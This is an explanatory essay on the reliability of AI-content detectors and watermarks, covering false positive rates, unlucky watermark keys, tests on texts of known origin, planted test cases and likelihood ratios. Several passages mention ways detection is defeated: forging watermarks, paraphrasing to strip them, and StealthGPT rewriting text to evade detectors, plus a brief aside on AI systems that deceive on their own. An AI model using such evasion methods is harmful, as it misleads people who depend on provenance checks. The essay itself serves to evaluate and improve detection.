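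Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, altering them in 30 ways such as compression and cropping. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector identified 99.98% of the marked pictures overall and 98.06% under the most severe combinations of changes. These are the developers' own figures, and the p-values are reliable only if the pictures people check resemble those in the sample, a weakness the detector shares with trained classifiers.

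### What a positive result establishes

Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says a positive result means that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. The result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. The watermark also contains no information about who used Claude.

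Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" on its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It adds that people may have changed a text or combined it with other material after Claude processed it. Someone may also have forged the mark, which Dathathri and colleagues call spoofing and list among the known weaknesses of such watermarks. For pictures, Gowal and colleagues suggest guarding against forgery by also checking for a match in a database of images that the AI provider's systems have generated.

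A watermark would therefore not settle whether a reviewer broke the rules of the conferences in Saha and colleagues' study, which let reviewers use AI to polish their text but not to generate it. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it chooses so few words that the detector may find nothing. But if Claude rewrites most of a reviewer's sentences, the detector may not distinguish the result from a review Claude wrote from scratch.

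Most people also cannot run the check. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and educational institutions. Everyone else has to trust whoever ran the check, unless they receive proof that it was run as claimed.

### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. The author may have used another company's model, which has a different key or no watermark, used Claude before it had a watermark, or paraphrased Claude's answer. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is. The watermark also has few word choices to work with in short passages, factual passages, and code, where a different word would often break the program.

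Someone who gets a negative result from one company's detector might try several others, but each extra check increases the risk of a false positive. If six independent checks each have a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6%. Wang and Li saw an increase of about this size when they checked text under six tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They recommend dividing the p-value threshold by the number of checks, so to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each of six checks would need a p-value below about 0.17%. The stricter threshold makes marked texts harder to catch.

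### Repeated phrases

The green list formula treats each scored word as a separate coin toss. But if a text repeats a phrase ten times, the key gives its words the same colours each time. The detector then counts the same tosses ten times, so a chance result can look like strong evidence.

Wang and Li measured the effect on human text with their own watermark, ByteMark, which works on the bytes computers use to store text. They ran the detector with five keys on three English collections and on Chinese and German web pages, scoring up to 400 characters of each document. One version of the test counted every repeat, and the other counted each combination of context and byte only once. The table gives the share of human documents that exceeded each threshold.

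| Threshold | Expected | Chinese, all repeats | Chinese, counted once | German, all repeats | German, counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z above 2 | 2.28% | 5.11% | 1.89% | 3.95% | 2.11% |
| z above 3 | 0.135% | 1.31% | 0.08% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| z above 4 | 0.003% | 0.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On Chinese text, counting every repeat of a combination roughly doubled the false positive rate at the lowest threshold and multiplied it by more than 100 at the highest. So a strict threshold gives little protection against false positives when the formula behind it is wrong. Counting each combination only once solved the problem in every collection.

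Other recent checks also found false positive rates close to the advertised ones. *VOW* (2026) ran its detector on a million passages of web text at a threshold of one in 100,000 and got six false positives, compared with about ten expected by chance. *TextSeal2* (2026) tested ten keys on 10,000 unmarked language model answers and measured rates between 0.08% and 0.13%, compared with an advertised 0.1%.

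### Unlucky keys

A company picks one key and uses it on every text, so a rate that is correct on average over many keys can still be wrong for the key in use. *AutoMark* (2026) separates the requirement that the rate be correct on average from the stricter requirement that it be correct for each key, and reports that several existing schemes fail the stricter one.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, explain how a key can be unlucky. English texts share many common word pairs, such as "of the". When the green list depends only on the previous word, the key permanently fixes the colour of each pair. If it happens to make many common pairs green, almost every English text will score higher on the check, even without a watermark.

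Suppose a detector flags 200-word passages with at least 117 green words, a threshold that about 1% of unmarked passages should reach. Suppose also that every passage contains the same 20 common pairs. An average key makes ten of them green. A key that makes 15 of them green raises the false positive rate to about 4%, while one that makes only five green lowers it to less than 0.1%. About one key in 50 would make 15 or more green. Counting repeated pairs only once within each passage does not help, because different passages share the same pairs.

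Dao and colleagues looked for such keys by drawing 1,000 at random for each watermark and running the detectors on unmarked material, including 12 text collections. Most collections had 10,000 items, and the texts were up to 1,000 tokens long. The target false positive rate was 1%, and the researchers called a key bad if its actual rate on a collection exceeded 1.5%. With 10,000 items, a good key would exceed that limit by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

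The table gives the share of bad keys on ordinary web pages and on Python code. The first two columns of results use the threshold from each scheme's formula, and the last two use a threshold that the researchers recalibrated for each key on a separate sample of 10,000 web pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the Gumbel-max scheme in 2022. textGrain is OpenAI's watermark, which the researchers rebuilt from its technical report.

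| Watermark | Web pages, formula | Code, formula | Web pages, recalibrated | Code, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9.6% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 23.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 10.4% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 23.8% |
| SynthID-Text, average score | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| SynthID-Text, Bayesian score | – | – | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| textGrain | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

With the formula's threshold, the average false positive rate over all keys was at most 1% for every scheme in the table, so pooling the keys in a test would have hidden any bad ones. GaussMark, another scheme in the study, averaged 0.99% on chat logs, yet 17.1% of its keys were bad there, compared with 0.4% on Wikipedia.

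The green list and Gumbel-max schemes use one preceding token as context, while SynthID-Text and textGrain use four. Few sequences of four tokens occur often enough to affect many texts, which explains why SynthID-Text and textGrain had no bad keys on web pages. Code is more repetitive, since many files begin with the same licence notice. When Dao and colleagues gave a simplified green list scheme four tokens of context, its share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web pages, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on code. Longer contexts also make the watermark easier to remove, because changing one token alters the context for the next four.

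Wang and Li pooled their results over five keys, so their test is good evidence that counting repeats only once corrects the average, but little evidence about any particular key. If one key in ten were bad, five random keys would include no bad ones 59% of the time, and pooling could hide any that were included. *DenMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for models that refine a whole text in several passes, reports results for individual keys. The highest rates among its 100 keys were 0.96% and 0.98% on the two models tested, both below the advertised 1%. This is much stronger evidence, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a problem that affects one key in 100.

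### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration removed nearly all the bad keys on web pages, where the new texts resembled the sample. On code, it made the green list and Gumbel-max schemes worse. A key that flags too few web pages gets a lower threshold to compensate. Unless that key also flags too little code, the lower threshold produces extra false positives on code.

SynthID-Text's Bayesian score failed much more severely. After recalibration on web pages, its average false positive rate was 1.1% on other web pages and 0.4% on Wikipedia, but 10.7% on company emails, 20.8% on legal texts and 34.1% on code. All 1,000 keys were bad on code, so unlucky draws cannot be the cause. The score must be higher on unmarked code than on unmarked web pages. With the same watermark, the simple average, which has a formula, kept a mean false positive rate of about 1% on code.

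The 34% was not measured on Google's or Anthropic's own detector, and neither company has published the full details of what it uses. Dao and colleagues think Google uses a version of the Bayesian score, because the original paper concentrates on it, but they could not confirm this. They calibrated the detector on web pages alone. A company could add code, emails and legal texts to its sample, but it would still have to anticipate every kind of text people might check and keep the sample up to date. When the researchers set thresholds on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, the Bayesian detector deteriorated faster than any other.

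A positive result on code calls for particular caution until a provider publishes results for code. Anthropic's own account implies that marked code is harder to catch than marked prose, and Dao and colleagues' results suggest that unmarked code may also be easier to flag by mistake. Both problems make a positive result weaker evidence that the code is marked.

The image watermarks in the study had similar trouble. When the researchers calibrated one of them, Tree-Ring, on everyday photographs, the share of bad keys on chest X-rays rose from 4.3% to 40.1%. The study did not include SynthID-Image, and nobody has published a comparable test of it. But SynthID-Image also takes its p-values from held-out pictures, so its error rate could shift on unfamiliar kinds of image too.

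### A stricter threshold

Where a watermark has a reliable formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold. They flag only texts with a p-value of 0.0025% or less, to keep the overall risk of a false positive below 1%. If the average false positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, then at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because more such keys would push the average too high. The chance of drawing one of those keys is therefore at most 0.5%, and the chance of a false positive with any other key is also at most 0.5%, so the total risk is at most 1%. This reasoning needs no sample of unmarked text, so it applies to unfamiliar material as long as the formula holds.

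With this threshold, the researchers found no bad keys for any of the watermarks that have a formula, even on code. The detection rate on 1,000-token texts fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list scheme, and from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text's average score. The rate falls further for shorter texts. The 200-word passage with 128 green words, whose p-value was 0.00004, would just miss the new threshold of 0.000025.

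The stricter threshold cannot fix the Bayesian score, which has no formula. Dao and colleagues advise against using detectors that depend on calibration samples wherever a false positive would do serious harm. They also want developers to report false positive rates for many individual keys on several kinds of text. A university that receives a positive result on a student's program could then look up how often the detector flags human-written code.

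## Measuring error rates on cases with known answers

A university that cannot find a published false positive rate for students' code can measure one. It can run the detector on programs that people certainly wrote and programs that a language model certainly wrote, then count the mistakes in each group. The same procedure works for essays, photographs or anything else whose origin someone can establish without the detector. Choosing the items takes more work than running the detector.

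### Items of certain origin

Old text is the easiest source of human writing. In *pangram is good*, Wheeler (2026) suggests submitting text from before 2022, because ChatGPT came out late that year and earlier tools were too poor for serious use. Testers can generate machine text themselves.

An old date doesn't guarantee that a text is free of machine writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 11,689 documents labelled as fully human from 24 public datasets, then left out 2,002 of them when counting false positives. Some old web pages had AI-written summaries attached, and the researchers suspected that machines had translated other documents. If they had kept these documents, they would have counted mistakes in the labels as detector errors.

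Old text may also have been in the detector's training data, as Saha and colleagues' public peer reviews could have been. To test whether Pangram simply memorizes such text, the blogger veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, bought 45 old books that had no digital edition, cut off the spines and scanned the pages. Pangram split the text into 8,029 segments and labelled one "AI" and three "AI-assisted". The blogger traced the flags to the scanning software, itself an AI program, which had added spurious tables to blank pages. It is therefore worth checking the history of each flagged item before counting it as an error.

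Test items can also contain clues that real cases lack. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to act as detectors and explain their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date from before 2022 as evidence that no AI was involved. The researchers then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. For Opus and two other leading models, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when the researchers repeated the prompt. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas.

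Pangram's developers once missed a clue of this kind. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) describes an early version that did well on Wikipedia articles held back from training but poorly on articles the staff had collected by hand. The dataset had formatted the pronunciation guides in human articles oddly, and the classifier had learned to rely on that formatting. The held-back articles had the same formatting, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

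### Matching the test to the work

Error rates vary with the kind of writing. In Pangram's own tests, which Emi reports, the detector wrongly flagged 0.004% of academic essays but 0.23% of recipes, nearly 60 times the rate. It wrongly flagged 0.016% of English Wikipedia and 0.08% of Arabic Wikipedia. Pangram's overall figure of about 1 in 10,000 would therefore be much too low for a recipe site.

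An organisation's own archive is often the closest match to its current work. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so few if any applicants in the 2020 to 2022 cycles could have used it. The table gives the lowest and highest false positive rates in those three cycles.

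| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An admissions office that treated Pangram's "mixed" label as evidence of cheating would have wrongly suspected nearly 12% of the 2022 applicants. Rates were highest in 2022, so a few of those flags could be correct, but even in 2020 the rate was 6.3%.

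The second column matters more to an office that judges applicants instead of essays. The risk of a false flag grows with each essay, as it does with each extra watermark check. If the errors were independent, a rate of 2.8% per essay would flag 1 − 0.972⁵, or 13%, of applicants, which is close to the actual figure. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) repeats a similar calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for a whole degree. A student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work to a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 has a 5% to 10% chance of at least one false flag.

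Testers should also compare groups of writers. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring after Liang and colleagues' results with 2023 detectors, but their study covered only applicants to one programme who were already writing for an American university.

Even a perfectly matched archive becomes less representative over time. Requarth argues that people are picking up the habits of language models, which would make their writing easier to mistake for a machine's. A university cannot tell from essays written in 2020 whether this has happened, but it could check by having current students write under supervision and adding those essays to the test.

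Detectors also change over time. Requarth describes how James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal took three opinion articles that researchers had scored with Pangram and ran them through Pangram's website. The researchers' database labelled two of the articles "mixed" and the third "AI". On the website, one of the "mixed" articles came back as 100% human, the other as 100% AI, and the third article as 44% AI. An update between the two runs could explain the differences, but Requarth does not establish the cause. He has since corrected parts of his post and now considers Pangram quite accurate on fully AI-generated text.

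Testers therefore need to record the detector's version and use the same one throughout, which is called pinning. This may be impossible in everyday use. GPTZero, for example, says its website and programming interface always run the latest model, so an organisation that relies on it would have to repeat the test after each update.

### Four detectors and six kinds of writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, followed most of this procedure. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs and excerpts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length, for a total of 7,968 machine texts. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2.

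The table shows false positive rates by genre, at thresholds chosen to suit each detector and genre.

| Genre (average length) | Human passages | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 200 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 51.8% |
| Blogs (199 words) | 200 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
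| News (460 words) | 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 192 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Novels (967 words) | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

The commercial detectors made most of their mistakes on reviews, the shortest texts, and also missed the most machine-written texts there. All three had their highest miss rate (100% minus the detection rate) on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2% for Pangram, 4.5% for Originality.ai and 7% for GPTZero.

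Results for passages of under 50 words suggest that length itself affects error rates, though reviews and novels also differ in other ways. Pangram's false positive rate on Amazon reviews rose from 0.5% overall to 1.9% for short ones, and GPTZero's rose from 2.4% to 3.0%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. Some groups were tiny. Pangram's 22% miss rate on short news passages by Claude Opus 4 appears to be two missed texts out of nine.

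These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they then used to count errors. A new user has no passages with known answers to help choose a threshold. When the researchers instead set every threshold at 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. With the chosen thresholds, it missed at most 4.4% in any genre.

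Some of the machine texts were also unlike anything a cheat would submit. As an example of a short AI passage, Jabarian and Imas print Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write jokes about people with dwarfism. Its origin is certain, but a detector's success on it is little evidence of how well the detector catches fake blog posts.

The researchers also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram still missed no more than 5% of the rewritten texts in any combination of genre and model. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

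### The dispute over GPTZero's score

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong part of its detector's output. The detector's programming interface returns several numbers, called fields. The researchers used "average_generated_prob", which the company says is an average over sentences and unsuitable for classifying whole documents. It says they should have used the document's label or the fields that give the probability of each label. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* (2025) gives users the same advice, but the company last updated that page about two weeks after the study appeared.

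GPTZero reran the test on the same texts. The first two rows below are calculated from the rates Jabarian and Imas published for a threshold of 0.5.

| Analysis | Human texts flagged (of 1,992) | Machine texts missed (of 7,968) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, by Jabarian and Imas | 14 | 109 |
| Pangram, by Jabarian and Imas | 0 | 153 |
| GPTZero, by GPTZero | 1 | 52 |
| Pangram, by GPTZero | 1 | 85 |

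Fourteen errors in 1,992 is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.2%. One error is 0.05%, with an interval from almost zero to 0.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the company changed three things at once. It read a different field, counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as flags, and used a model version from December 2025, several months after the study. We can't tell from its figures how much of the improvement came from changing the field.

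The new labelling rule probably mattered, because Pangram's misses also fell by almost half. GPTZero had counted Pangram's "possibly AI" label as a flag, and seems to have used Pangram's results from the original study. Settling the dispute would require reading both fields from the same run of the same version. Until then, the original study is weak evidence that GPTZero wrongly flags more human text than Pangram, and the rerun is weak evidence that GPTZero catches more AI text.

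A university running its own test can avoid this problem by recording the label its staff will actually see and act on.

### Ninety-nine authors and their imitators

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors. It used each detector's own verdict at the default setting, which avoids any dispute over fields. The human texts were 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

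For each author, the testers showed three language models five real passages and asked for a new piece in the same style. They also asked each model to write on the same topic from a prompt of only a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts. The testers counted a machine text as caught only if the detector labelled it "AI", not "mixed".

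| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations missed if "mixed" counts as caught | 18 of 297 | 26 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Pangram missed almost nothing with the plain prompts, but its miss rate rose to 10% (95% interval about 7% to 14%) when the prompt included five sample passages. A tester who used only the plain prompts would therefore have underestimated how often it can miss imitations. Scientific writing was hardest for all three detectors. Pangram missed 25 of the 99 scientific imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because there were only 33 Gemini texts, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

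Counting "mixed" as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. In Epoch AI's test this added no false positives, because neither detector labelled any human passage "mixed". On the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, it would have greatly increased the number of applicants falsely suspected. The results may differ because professional writers' prose is easier to recognize as human than applicants' essays, or because the versions of Pangram differed. Either way, Epoch AI's result does not justify an admissions office acting on "mixed" labels.

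### How many cases a claim needs

A test that finds no false positives does not show that the false positive rate is zero. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, ran 200 human texts through Pangram and GPTZero, found no errors and reported a "zero false positive rate". But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would make no errors on 200 of them about 13% of the time.

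More generally, if the true rate is r and the cases are independent, the probability of no errors in n cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a detector's true error rate is r, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent cases is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if it makes no errors on n cases, its error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. For 200 texts, that limit is 1.5%. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

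The table applies this to six tests of Pangram. Wheeler cites the one on legal briefs.

| Test of Pangram | Human items | False positives | Rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Legal briefs | 800 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| veryfineprint, after removing the scanner's inventions | 8,029 | 0 | 0.04% |
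| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |

Pangram claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that claim would take a test of about 30,000 human-written items with no false positives, and none of these tests is nearly that large. Together they contain one false positive in 21,203 items, which supports a rate below about 1 in 4,500. At the claimed rate we would expect about two, so the results are consistent with the claim but don't establish it. The tests also used several versions of the detector, and one of Desai's collaborators works for Pangram.

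The company has since claimed one error per 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Supporting that claim would take 72,000 clean cases. Emi says Pangram's test sets contain up to ten million examples, so the company may well have enough data. Outsiders who want to check the claim need their own data. Desai and colleagues put Pangram's standard price at $376 per 1,000 documents of average length in their collection, so 30,000 would cost about $11,000.

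A detector that meets its claimed error rate can still fail a test that allows no errors. If a company claims an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the detector has only about a 22% chance of making no errors in 30,000 cases. A larger test that tolerates a few errors is fairer.

Most organisations don't need to verify an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. A university that only wants to know whether the rate on its students' work is below 1% needs about 300 clean essays, which would be more useful for this than 10,000 passages from novels.

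These figures assume that the cases are independent. Epoch AI warns that its passages are not fully independent, because it took five from each author. In the extreme case, where a detector flags either all of an author's passages or none, the test has only 99 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.6% to 3%. The 8,029 segments from old books came from 45 volumes, and in the same extreme case they would show only that the rate is below about 7%. The correct limits probably lie between those for the extreme case and those for full independence. Testers who can choose should add authors rather than more passages by the same ones.

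### Planted cases

A one-off test measures the detector only under test conditions. Staff may upload real items differently, the supplier may update the program, and reviewers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. To measure everyday performance, an organisation can add cases with known answers, called planted cases, to the live work without announcing them.

Airports have done this for decades using threat image projection. While a security officer watches X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to a real bag. The officer then learns from a message either that the threat they reported was artificial or that they missed one. The airport can use the records to calculate its officers' detection rate during ordinary shifts, which it couldn't do from real bombs because they are far too rare.

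The software adds its image after the machine has scanned the bag, so the method tests the officer but not the scanner, the search that follows or whether security catches items hidden under a passenger's coat. Undercover testers carrying real objects test more of the process. In 2015 ABC News reported that such testers had got banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

Planting cases can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If an airport plants many threats, its officers may become better at finding them. That is useful, but the measured detection rate will then be too high for a checkpoint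 without plants.

The physicists at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, used planted signals to test nearly their whole detection process. A few people had permission to secretly move the detectors' mirrors, imitating the effect of a passing wave. In September 2010 the analysis software picked up a strong signal that seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. The physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog. They spent months examining it, estimated that noise would produce something similar less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper. In March 2011 the collaboration's leaders opened an envelope in front of the members and revealed that the signal had been planted.

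The exercise tested the instruments, the software and the physicists' willingness to announce a discovery. In an earlier exercise in 2007, by contrast, the analysts noticed the planted signal but judged the evidence too weak to claim a detection. Planted signals also cast doubt on genuine ones. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, many members' first thought was that someone had planted it, and the leaders had to confirm that nobody had.

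A university could use the same method by mixing essays from 2019, and some that it has generated, into this year's submissions. It would need a secure list of the planted essays so that nobody opens a misconduct case against a former student. It would also need to remove dates and other clues, because essays that staff can recognize as planted are of little use for measuring error rates.

### The experimenter's regress

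The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and wrote about both of the fake signals planted in LIGO's data. He had earlier raised a more basic doubt about testing detectors. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber's critics concluded that his detector was faulty, but he could reply that theirs were.

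In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that the experiments alone could not settle such a dispute. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth in the numbers Weber claimed. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and they did not know the right answer until they had a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It does not arise when success is obvious. For example, Collins had also studied scientists building a type of laser, who could tell that one worked because its beam vaporized concrete.

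The philosopher of science Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists can escape the circle by calibrating a detector with a surrogate signal, which they produce themselves to resemble the one they are looking for. Weber's critics had done this by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis picked up more of the pulses than Weber's did.

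Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, and that his method might suit real waves better. His critics then applied his method to their own recordings and still found nothing. There was also independent evidence against him. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own recordings and another laboratory's, but the two sets of recordings turned out to be about four hours apart. Franklin concluded that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim.

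Collins answered that calibration only moves the problem, because people must still judge whether a pulse is similar enough to a gravitational wave, and the calibration cannot confirm that judgment. He is right, but the judgment is much safer in some cases than in others.

Old essays give a fairly safe measure of a text detector's false positive rate. An essay from 2019 is a real example of what the detector must not flag, and it differs from a current essay mainly in its topics and in whatever habits people have since picked up from AI. Miss rates are harder to establish, as Wheeler points out, because nobody knows whether the texts that testers generate resemble the ones people try to pass off as their own. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the plain AI texts but a tenth of the imitations, although both came from the same models and covered the same topics. Epoch AI did not test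 AI texts that a student had then edited by hand, which may differ again.

Testers can find out how much this matters by varying the surrogate. If the miss rate hardly changes across many models, prompts and ways of editing, it will probably hold for the next variation too. If one extra instruction raises it from 0% to 10%, the tester has good reason to expect a higher miss rate with people trying to avoid detection. This approach works for text because anyone can generate AI writing and be certain of its origin. It is harder to apply to deception by AI systems because researchers often have to construct their examples, and a system instructed to lie may differ from one that deceives on its own.

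## Turning a score into a degree of belief

Suppose a university has tested a text detector on essays of known origin. The detector caught 95% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. When it flags a new essay, the university wants to know the probability that a machine wrote it, but cannot calculate that from these two rates alone.

### What a flag means in 10,000 texts

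The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are machine-written. Suppose a detector flags 95% of machine-written texts and 1% of human ones. If 10% of 10,000 texts are machine-written, it flags 950 of the 1,000 machine texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are machine-written, it flags 95 of the 100 machine texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 49% of its flags are right.

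| Share machine-written | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right | Machine texts among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.05% |

The detector is equally good in every row. In a test on equal numbers of human and machine texts, almost all of its flags would be correct, but when most of the texts are human-written, half of its flags could be wrong.

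When machine texts are rare, lowering the false positive rate improves the reliability of flags far more than raising the detection rate. If 1% of texts are machine-written, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1% of human texts is right in only 50% of its flags. One that catches 95% of them but flags only 0.1% of human texts is right in 91%.

### The likelihood ratio

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one machine text for every nine human ones, a share of 10%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a verdict is for a machine text than for a human one. For a flag it is 95% / 1% = 95, and

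odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

If a detector flags 95% of machine-written texts and 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by 95. Odds of 1 to 9 become 95 to 9, a probability of 91%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99, or 49%. If the detector does not flag the text, the likelihood ratio is 5% / 99%, so the odds fall to about a twentieth of their previous value.

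This separates what the tester knows about the detector from what the user knows about the text. A teacher who has watched a student draft an essay in class might put the odds of machine writing at 1 to 999 before running the detector. A flag would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 9%.

Forensic scientists report evidence in this form for the same reason. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010 and that a European network was working to introduce them in nearly sixty laboratories. An expert may know how often two voices or glass fragments match by chance, but not whether the suspect has an alibi. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, leaves the wider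 judgment to the judge or jury, who hear all the evidence. If an expert did know of an alibi and gave a personal estimate of guilt that reflected it, a jury could easily count the alibi twice.

The guidance also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. A disciplinary panel would commit it if it reasoned that, because the detector flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged essay has only a 1% chance of being human. If 1% of essays are machine-written, the chance is 51%.

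### A ratio for a different question

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so a high ratio can mislead people who have a third in mind. Voice examiners in criminal cases compare a disputed recording with a genuine recording of the suspect. Their ratio measures how much better the disputed recording fits the suspect than a different speaker. A clone of the suspect's voice can get a high ratio because it sounds like the suspect.

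In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested this with a practising Czech examiner, who processed 20 recordings of four public figures with the usual casework tools. The examiner knew that some recordings might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings received ratios between 3.1 and 388. Four clones from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, all received ratios below 1, which favour a different speaker. Four clones from a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs received 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The examiner did not mention possible synthesis in the conclusions for the two highest-scoring clones, although one had a clearly higher pitch than the genuine voice.

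The experiment had only one examiner and four speakers, so it shows that this mistake can happen but not how often. A court that suspects cloning needs a separate ratio comparing a clone with genuine speech. Malinka and colleagues say an examiner should use a deepfake detector for this only after validating and calibrating it under conditions like those of the case, and should otherwise call the recording's origin inconclusive.

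Trained examiners did not reliably distinguish cloned speech from genuine speech by ear. In a separate task without forensic tools, a second examiner labelled all 16 sentences from the fully cloned ElevenLabs recordings synthetic, but also 11 of 16 genuine sentences, so the likelihood ratio for that label was only about 1.5. The first examiner labelled none of the genuine sentences synthetic but identified only four of the 16 cloned ones.

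### From scores to ratios

The ratio of 95 is an average over all flagged texts. A text that barely passes the threshold deserves less suspicion than one with a very high score. A tester can get a ratio for each score by comparing how common that score is among machine and human texts. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) does this for speech by fitting one curve to the scores of fake recordings and another to those of genuine ones, then dividing one curve by the other.

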